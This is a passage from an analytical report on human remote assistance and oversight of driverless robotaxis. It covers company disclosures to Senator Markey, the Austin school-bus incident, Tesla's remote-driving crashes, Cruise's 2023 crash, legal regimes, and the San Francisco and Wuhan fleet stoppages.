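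Simulating what would have happened if the driver had done nothing gives much stronger evidence that drivers prevented collisions than counting disengagements does. Waymo published such an analysis in 2020, covering about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and in the simulations another 29 would have happened if drivers had not taken over. Waymo ran the simulations itself, and the results depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

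The same figures help explain why the job is so hard. Twenty-nine prevented contacts in 6.1 million miles is one every 210,000 miles. A safety driver who covered 100 miles per shift would prevent one about every 2,100 shifts, or roughly once every eight years of full-time work.

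## Remote help for robotaxis: company disclosures and incident reports

When a company removes the safety driver from a robotaxi, most of the human backup moves to a control room. Waymo's remote staff advise the car, while Tesla's may also drive it. Much of what the public knows about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The companies had an interest in presenting their vehicles as independent. For instance, Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that the software in Aurora's driverless lorries acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely".

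### How a Waymo car gets help

When a Waymo car's software detects an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an available remote agent who has passed the training for that type of request. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a construction site with an unusual pattern of cones, where an agent might tell the software which lane the cones close.

The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. Some of the car's questions need only a yes or no. For others, the agent marks a lane as closed, requests a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path. The software checks each suggestion against its own sensor data and can reject it. In one Waymo video, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. If advice doesn't get the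 car moving, a roadside crew may have to drive it away.

Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". The car sends some requests as a precaution, when it could confidently proceed without help, and its software keeps assessing the scene while it waits. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that nobody watches its cars between requests, to show that they don't depend on constant supervision. This also means that a car that is confident but wrong sends no request and gets no help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) uses a shooting scene in Austin to illustrate the limits of remote supervision when the public needs urgent intervention. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its staff do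 monitor the fleet, though they give guidance only when a car requests it. Zoox also tracks how busy the staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

Waymo's most experienced agents form an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which deals with collisions, police and towing. Waymo has built a tool that lets them move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

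People disagree about whether a remote assistant is a driver. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", even if they don't fully operate the car. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares remote assistants to air traffic controllers, because they guide the car without steering it. Both descriptions fit the facts. The label matters mainly in law, because a driver needs a valid licence and may be liable for mistakes. But whatever the law calls the job, an agent who decides whether a car may pass a school bus needs to know the rule for doing so.

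### The wrong answer in Austin

Waymo's software can reject a remote agent's advice, but it followed wrong advice on East Oltorf Street in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB, the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three human-driven cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. After the Waymo car requested help, a fourth passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. The agent's incorrect answer, "No", led the Waymo car to pass the bus, and a fifth human-driven car followed it.

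Five human drivers therefore broke the same Texas law. In fairness to Waymo, its software behaved better than any of them until the remote agent intervened. The traffic passing the bus may also have made the wrong answer seem plausible to the agent, though the NTSB hasn't suggested this.

The case shows a gap in the companies' main reassurance, that their software will reject bad advice. This safeguard works best when the advice contradicts the sensor data and is weakest when the data don't settle the question. The software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it detects the cyclist. But it requested help with the bus because it could not determine the answer with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

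One possible safeguard is to require a second agent to agree before the car moves. Only a "No" would need this check, because a wrong "Yes" just keeps the car waiting. If each agent wrongly answered "No" once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. The actual rate could be higher, because the same poor picture could mislead both agents.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan rather than overseas, and a delay of a fraction of a second matters little when a bus is stationary with its stop arms extended.

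The NTSB has not announced a probable cause. Its investigation also covers a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, and the agency later added one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

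Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because their software could let them pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. The company said it had already updated them all by mid-November. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six.

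Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations lead to citations only if someone notices them. The NTSB's preliminary notice describes an agent's answer only in the 12 January case, so nobody outside the investigations can tell how many of the other violations came from bad advice. That number matters because better bus detection might reduce requests for help but would not stop an agent from giving the wrong answer.

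### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's staff have more direct powers than Waymo's. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, they can advise the car, change its path, unlock its doors, reboot its systems and nudge it forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it remotely. They can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and the software then limits them to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

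Remote driving addresses a weakness of relying on advice alone. A Waymo car that rejects every suggestion has to wait for a roadside crew, possibly in a traffic lane, while Tesla can try to move its car remotely within minutes. But a remote driver's mistake directly affects how the car moves, and Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA describe several such mistakes.

In July 2025, a safety monitor on board a Tesla Robotaxi requested help because the car would not go forward. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. In May, a remote driver in Houston tried to get a car out of a dead-end street, drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Electrek's *Tesla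 remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes all three crashes. By October there had been five such crashes, according to Lambert's (2026) *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*.

The speed limit probably reduced the damage, since a car at 10 miles per hour has one-ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30. Low speed also gives a remote driver more time to react, but at 8 miles per hour a car still moves 1.8 metres during the half-second delay that researchers measured on a test car in Luxembourg. Tesla's delay is unknown, so the fence crash could have come from latency, a poor view or bad driving. A driver in the car might also have missed the hidden stump. In the fence and barricade crashes, a second person was in the car and evidently didn't stop it in time.

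As Lambert points out, every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but that is because a successful rescue produces no crash report. The data therefore can't show how often takeovers fail. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many times its staff have taken control, and five crashes would be one in 1,000 if they had done so 5,000 times but one in ten if they had done so 50 times.

According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, the car had already stopped or could not proceed in four of the five crashes. In two, Tesla's report mentioned a remote driver only in the written description, not in the field meant for that purpose, so a count of remote-driving crashes based on the coded data alone would have missed them.

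Motorhead also found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. Neither company lets its staff drive cars remotely, so this is expected. The finding doesn't show that remote advice is harmless, because a crash database would not record errors like the wrong answer in Austin, which caused no crash.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey's office sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. It published its findings on 31 March as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None of the companies disclosed how often its remote staff intervene.

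May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that the numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead. California's disengagement reports support this argument, since Apple improved its reported rate by changing what it counted. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests reveals little about its software, which resolves most of them without help. It also said requests per mile have fallen over time. Much of Waymo's objection would not apply to another figure Markey requested, the proportion of sessions that changed the car's driving plan. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That suggests its software has become better at avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions has risen or fallen.

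A stronger reply is that safety depends on software and staff together. Waymo reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. That figure already includes any of those crashes that bad advice from remote staff contributed to. It doesn't show how much the safety record depends on remote staff, or whether the record would hold if the fleet grew faster than the staff. Claims Journal has reported plans for a fleet of 20,000 cars. At the February ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty. It could manage with fewer if its cars need help less often by then, but only Waymo has the data to judge that.

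The companies were more willing to disclose latency. The table shows the one-way delays in Markey's report. A dash means the report has no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | – |
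| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats the variation as a safety problem and cites research that remote driving becomes dangerous at 300 milliseconds. That figure comes from the simulator experiment in which people steered through a pylon slalom. The office acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous latency for remote assistance, which is much less sensitive to delay. Latency matters most at Tesla, which gave no figure and is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive remotely.

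Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than network distance, and noted that its two US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Over longer distances, however, the travel time of the signal becomes significant. Some of Waymo's agents in the Philippines are 8,500 miles from the cars, according to Axios, and light in optical fibre takes about 68 milliseconds to travel that far. Distance therefore probably explains more than half of the 100-millisecond gap between Waymo's domestic and overseas staff. Markey is right that the distance adds delay, but the delay is tolerable for this kind of work, as Waymo says.

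Licensing may be a more serious concern. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo says that it trains them in local US road rules, retrains all its agents every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to US staff. This may be adequate, since training for the job can cover more of it than a general driving test. The only agent whose mistake the NTSB has described was in the United States, so limiting the work to US-based agents would not have prevented that mistake.

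Shift lengths and breaks vary widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's staff work less than seven hours, not counting breaks, and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. A 12-hour night shift looks risky, at least when requests are rare, because people are poor at keeping their attention on a quiet display.

The most useful missing figure is how often agents answer wrongly. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and reviews samples of their work, so it presumably has an estimate. The company immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes until they complete more training. This could keep standards high, but it might make agents reluctant to report their own errors. If managers put too much weight on handling time, agents may answer before they understand the scene.

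In 2025, Waymo also commissioned TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company followed the industry's recommended practice. They also checked whether the work counted as assistance rather than remote driving. Such an audit is more independent than a letter, but it covers procedures and does not provide a published error rate.

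Markey is a critic of the industry who was preparing legislation, and his report's conclusions are harsher than some of its evidence warrants. Its facts come largely from the companies' own letters and follow-up messages. But the companies had little reason to exaggerate how much they rely on people, so their admissions of that reliance are more credible than the reassurances they gave.

### Cruise's rate of remote help and its 2023 crash

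Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed how often its cars got remote help. In November 2023, after the *New York Times* reported that staff had to assist the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The company also told CNBC that a car started a remote session every four to five miles, often before the car had determined that it needed help, and that Cruise had about one agent for every 15 to 20 cars.

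If a car needs an agent for 2% to 4% of its driving time, the fan-out is 25 to 50 cars per agent, so Cruise's ratio of 15 to 20 left some spare capacity for busy periods. If Waymo's cars needed help at the same rate, its 2026 ratio of 43 cars per agent would leave little or none. If most of Waymo's 3,000 cars are on the road at once, its 70 agents can help no more than about 2.3% of them at any moment. Waymo's cars therefore probably spend less of their driving time with an agent than Cruise's did, though they could request help just as often if each request took less time.

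When Cruise disclosed its rate, its cars were already off the road because of a crash in which remote help came too late to change the outcome. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

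The car seriously injured someone while its software was bringing it to a minimal risk condition. The dragging would have lasted only a few seconds, which is hardly enough time for a remote agent to connect, understand the scene and order a stop. Requiring the car to stay still after any collision with a person until a human approves a movement might have helped, provided that the software could recognise such a collision. This rule would also leave cars obstructing the road for longer after minor crashes.

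A Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, by contrast, stopped in its lane almost immediately. It had been travelling at 17 miles per hour when it braked, and the child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. But Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation. That design is safe only if the software can reliably tell whether someone is under the car.

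California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise also admitted submitting a false report that left out the dragging to federal regulators. This is a reason for caution about any company disclosure that has not been independently verified.

### Legal duties in Germany, Britain and the United States

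A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch it off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle signals a problem, the supervisor must assess the situation and decide whether to approve the proposed manoeuvre. If the vehicle signals that it needs to be deactivated, the supervisor must do so at once. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers.

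The vehicle must be designed to provide the data that the supervisor needs for a decision, and to reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, and must carry liability insurance that covers that person. In the Austin case, such a law would have made it clearer who was responsible for the answer, but would not have corrected it, because the requirement to reject dangerous manoeuvres has the same weakness as Waymo's safeguard.

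Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more responsibility on companies by making the firm behind an authorised self-driving system responsible for how the vehicle drives. When nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act makes it an offence, in certain circumstances, to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, which would be relevant to a case like Cruise's. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

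Under the Act, a vehicle is travelling autonomously if equipment on the vehicle controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A Waymo car that waits for advice would probably meet this definition, since the agent isn't ready to take over the driving. A Tesla being driven remotely would not, at least until the remote driver handed control back. A company whose cars were safe only because staff watched them constantly could not describe them as self-driving in Britain.

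The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's report, although California requires companies to report some details about response times and latency. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had urged NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. He also planned a bill to set standards for latency and for remote staff's locations and qualifications, and to require companies to report on their operations. Mandatory reports would probably do more good than a strict latency limit, which would constrain remote advice for little benefit.

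NHTSA's school-bus query is the closest federal action so far to the problem of wrong answers, because the agency will look for the causes of violations that continued after the software update. The agency is also examining how Tesla certified its Cybercab under federal safety standards. The car began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. If a Cybercab gets stuck in a dead-end street, a roadside crew can't get in and drive it out, so Tesla may have to rely more on its remote drivers.

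## Fleet-wide stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

A remote agent's wrong answer usually affects one car, but a single cause can stop large numbers of robotaxis in one evening. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, three months later. In these stoppages, the people who were supposed to help the cars could not keep up or get through.

### The San Francisco blackout

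On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, PG&E, told Smart Cities Dive that the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, halting and taking turns with other traffic. Sometimes the software also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

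In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline. The company said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 3 pm, it began calling some of them back, but only because its depots had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which made traffic worse. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or bring them in. It resumed most service the next day.

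The city's records show trouble well before 5 pm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing made jointly with the city's emergency, fire and police departments, describes three incidents in which Waymo cars hindered firefighters or ambulance crews:

- At 2:20 pm, the first fire crew to reach the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.
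- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28, and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come.
- At 5:32 pm, the city sent firefighters to a building near Grant Avenue and told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked the avenue anyway. A dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53.

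Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were already busy because emergency calls from the public were about 40% above average that day. Stopped Waymo cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because its staff put emergencies ahead of record-keeping. But it acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout.

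Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension prevents new trips, but every car on the road still has to reach a depot or a parking space and may meet more dark traffic signals on the way.

### How many cars stopped

By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so no more than 829 can have stalled. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of 1.9 per car. Some cars may have stopped several times and others not at all, so the number that stalled is unknown. After the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, as did SFCTA, the county transportation authority. That figure mistakenly counts stops as cars.

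The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm. California's definition covers only stops in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help, but Waymo says its total may include cars caught in ordinary traffic. A two-minute wait on a side street also counts the same as a 40-minute obstruction in front of an ambulance. The 1,593 stops lasted at least 53 hours in total and could have lasted several times longer, but Waymo has not published their durations.

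More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The city recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. Some of the cars Waymo retrieved were parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it doesn't say how many crossings needed an agent's approval or how long the cars waited for it. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, the cars made more than four crossings for each one. The software evidently handled most of the signals, but it failed at enough of them to block streets.

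### Explanations for the backlog

Waymo attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The blackout led hundreds of cars to send requests at once, and the earlier queueing example, though its request rates were invented, shows how quickly a backlog can grow when that happens. The backlog would also have made itself worse, because cars waiting for answers blocked traffic and put other cars into situations where they needed help.

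Waymo has not explained why requests surged at 5 pm, two hours after the outage peaked. The sun set shortly before then, and unlit junctions may have been harder for the software to interpret in the dark. Worsening traffic could also explain the surge.

Koopman, the vehicle-safety engineer, called the event an "operational management failure" in an Associated Press story published by Fortune. In his view, the company was unable to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having problems, but the cars' software had not failed. His view is compatible with Waymo's account, since the spike explains how the backlog formed and the late suspension helps explain its size.

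The city's records support Koopman. Dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 pm, nearly three hours before the suspension. Waymo had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during an emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. In Waymo's defence, an earlier suspension during the blackout could have made it harder for people to get home, because some train stations were closed.

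Smith, writing soon after the event, suggested several other possible causes, including a loss of communications, which would have prevented agents from reaching the cars however many were free. The outage knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The loss can't have been total, because Waymo's agents received a flood of requests and most of the cars eventually drove on. But Waymo has not disclosed how many cars lost their connection or for how long.

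Smith also suspected poor triage. Sorting and assigning requests badly can make delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would. Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking one another, so the order of the answers matters. Suppose three cars are queuing at a dark junction and an agent answers the rear car first. That car can't move until the others do, and by then the answer may be out of date and the car may have to send another request. If the agent starts with the front car, each answer clears space for the next car. A system that treats every car as independent can't choose that order. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage for operational problems, which suggests that Smith's suspicion had some basis.

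### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two changes to reduce the backlog. Its staff now get an internal alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and the company can mark a region as blacked out to give the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said at the hearing that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

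Reducing the number of requests is probably a better remedy than hiring more agents, because a company is unlikely to pay hundreds of people to sit idle until the next blackout. However, it removes a human check that Waymo once thought worth having. It also addresses only one kind of question, and a flood or an earthquake would raise different ones for many cars at once.

Waymo says it has also improved staffing for major incidents and given its hotline staff more training. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said at the hearing, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard" (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

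Waymo has been slower to release data. At a regulatory conference on 9 January, its representative refused to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company filed both three weeks later. At the March hearing, it declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many staff it had added for surges or when it would increase its capacity. It also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software.

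The city still has no access to data on where each car stopped and for how long. With those data, it could check whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations, hospitals or bus routes, and plan for the next emergency. Waymo may have good reason to protect details of its software, but the case for treating the location of a car stopped on a public street as a trade secret is weaker.

### Later disruptions in San Francisco

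The city does not appear to have had another power cut of this size in 2026, so the new approach to dark signals has not faced a comparable test. The cars' record in other disruptions is mixed.

WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* describes a recording of a private meeting in March, in which emergency officials from San Francisco and Austin complained to federal regulators about Waymo's cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, reported "backsliding" in the cars' behaviour, and a fire chief said they were frequently blocking access to fire stations. Carroll's department said, however, that its communication with Waymo had become more productive since the blackout.

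On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Remote agents could have done little, because advising a car doesn't clear traffic or recharge its battery. Waymo could have sent fewer cars to the event, since its date was known in advance.

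By November Waymo was withdrawing its cars earlier. It reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November and paused service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic. Before the next storms, Waymo suspended all San Francisco service from 4 am on 23 November, with no date for its return, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

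That last pause is close to what Koopman recommended after the blackout. It shows better judgement by Waymo's managers, but the cars themselves have not necessarily improved. It also depends on a forecast, so Waymo would not have time to take its cars off the streets before an earthquake.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic.

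One passenger's car stopped on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that the passenger's calls to customer service went unanswered and that, after about 30 minutes, a recorded message blamed a "network issue". Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Police reported no injuries.

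Some passengers struggled to reach help. One passenger quoted in a 凤凰网 news report, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said that the system repeatedly cut off calls made with the emergency button, and that customer service answered only after more than 20 calls. Another passenger got through with the emergency button in under 20 seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The agent said there was a network fault, offered a refund and let the passenger leave, but evidently could not get the car moving.

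Some passengers called the police instead. One, a 26-year-old livestreamer, did so after an hour in a car on an expressway, and the police arranged for someone to drive it to safety, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*. This override worked because a person could still physically take the controls.

The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. This would explain why so many stopped together. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, presents the lost connection as fact and adds that it triggered a rule requiring each car to stop where it was. It gives no source, so it only weakly supports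 Zhu's explanation. A Wuhan transport official promised in April that the authorities would publish their findings, but by early September Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had fixed.

### China's response

Apollo Go stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan the next day. In late April, a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide. Its unnamed sources said companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or expand to new cities. Three government agencies had met officials from the cities involved and told local governments to carry out safety reviews. The ministries did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after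 Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

China gradually began issuing permits again after the review ended in late June, Bloomberg's sources said in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers. By August passengers could book them in a few outer districts, where traffic is lighter than in the centre.

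China has also drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses the suspected cause. It would require a car to carry out a reasonable control strategy without remote help when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The draft seems to cover both overloaded remote agents, as in San Francisco, and lost connections. Its effect will depend on what counts as reasonable. If stopping in a live lane qualifies, the standard will have the same weakness that Smith found in the term "minimal risk condition".

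Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, contrasts China's freeze with the lack of a US federal law on driverless vehicles. The contrast is accurate but omits state regulation, such as the rules California adopted in April on how fast companies must answer first responders and clear their cars from an emergency area. China's freeze was a stronger reaction but came with no public explanation of the failure, while California's proceedings produced detailed accounts from Waymo and the city.

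### Too many requests and too little contact

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Power cut and dark traffic signals | Unspecified system failure, probably a lost connection |
| Extent | 829 cars in the area, 1,593 long stops | At least 100 cars |
| Main obstacle to human help | Too many requests for the agents available | Passengers struggled to reach staff, and staff could not readily move the cars |
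| How the stops ended | Over 96% of the time, the car drove on | Not disclosed, though people drove some cars away |
| Would more remote agents have helped? | Yes | Probably not |

Waymo's cars sent more requests for human help than the available staff could handle, though each request may have been sensible individually. More agents, better triage or fewer requests could have shortened the waits.

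In Wuhan, a shared system apparently failed, so extra agents would have faced the same broken connection. The useful safeguards there are a second communication channel, an emergency line that doesn't depend on the failed system, and software that can get a car out of traffic without outside help. At least one car seems to have still been able to move, since the passenger on the Third Ring Road said it pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded. If it could do that safely then, it is unclear why it could not have done so an hour earlier.

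Within each company's fleet, all the cars depended on something they shared. Human taxi drivers might drive badly in a blackout, but they would not all wait for permission from the same office.

### Why hundreds of stopped cars are worse than one

When a single driverless car can't work out what to do on a quiet street, stopping is usually the safest choice. Other drivers can go round it, an ambulance can take the next street, and an available remote agent can deal with it in seconds. But even one stopped car can be dangerous on a fast road, as the collisions in Wuhan showed.

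When hundreds of cars stop, these advantages disappear. Suppose an ambulance has to pass through 20 junctions, and blockages are independent. If stopped cars block one junction in 1,000, the ambulance has a 2% chance of meeting a blockage. If they block one in 20, the chance rises to 64%. A detour also helps less, because the next street is more likely to be blocked.

The people who could clear the streets are overloaded as well. All the stopped cars depend on the same agents, retrieval crews and hotline, and the crews have to drive through the same jams they are trying to clear. The event that stops the cars may also increase the need for ambulances and fire engines. In San Francisco, the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day.

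Software that decides for one car at a time can't easily account for the effect of many cars stopping at once. Waiting may be safer for a car's passengers than crossing a dark junction, but if cars across a city all wait, they can delay an ambulance. Someone has to set limits for the whole fleet, for example by withdrawing cars when the queue for help passes a certain length.

### What two cases cannot show about frequency

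The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan show that a single cause can disable large numbers of robotaxis and overwhelm or cut off their human backup. They aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, because outages that a fleet handles well rarely make the news. PG&E had six outages over that holiday season, according to KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis*, and a fair estimate would have to include how Waymo's cars performed in the other five. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages, but it has published no figures for them.

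Two events would give only a rough estimate of how often fleet-wide stoppages happen, even if researchers knew how long every robotaxi fleet had operated. If stoppages happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times that rate. But the rate is probably not constant. Software updates may remove one cause, and larger fleets may make the next failure more disruptive. To measure the risk, regulators would need reports of every large surge in requests and every lost connection, including those that caused no traffic jam.

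## Stopping a driverless vehicle from outside

During the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, the people closest to the cars were passengers, police officers and firefighters, none of whom operated them. Such people sometimes need a moving car to stop or a stopped car to get out of the way. Stopping a robotaxi is usually easier, since almost anyone can do it by standing in front of the car. Moving one requires the company's cooperation or a tow truck.

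### Passengers

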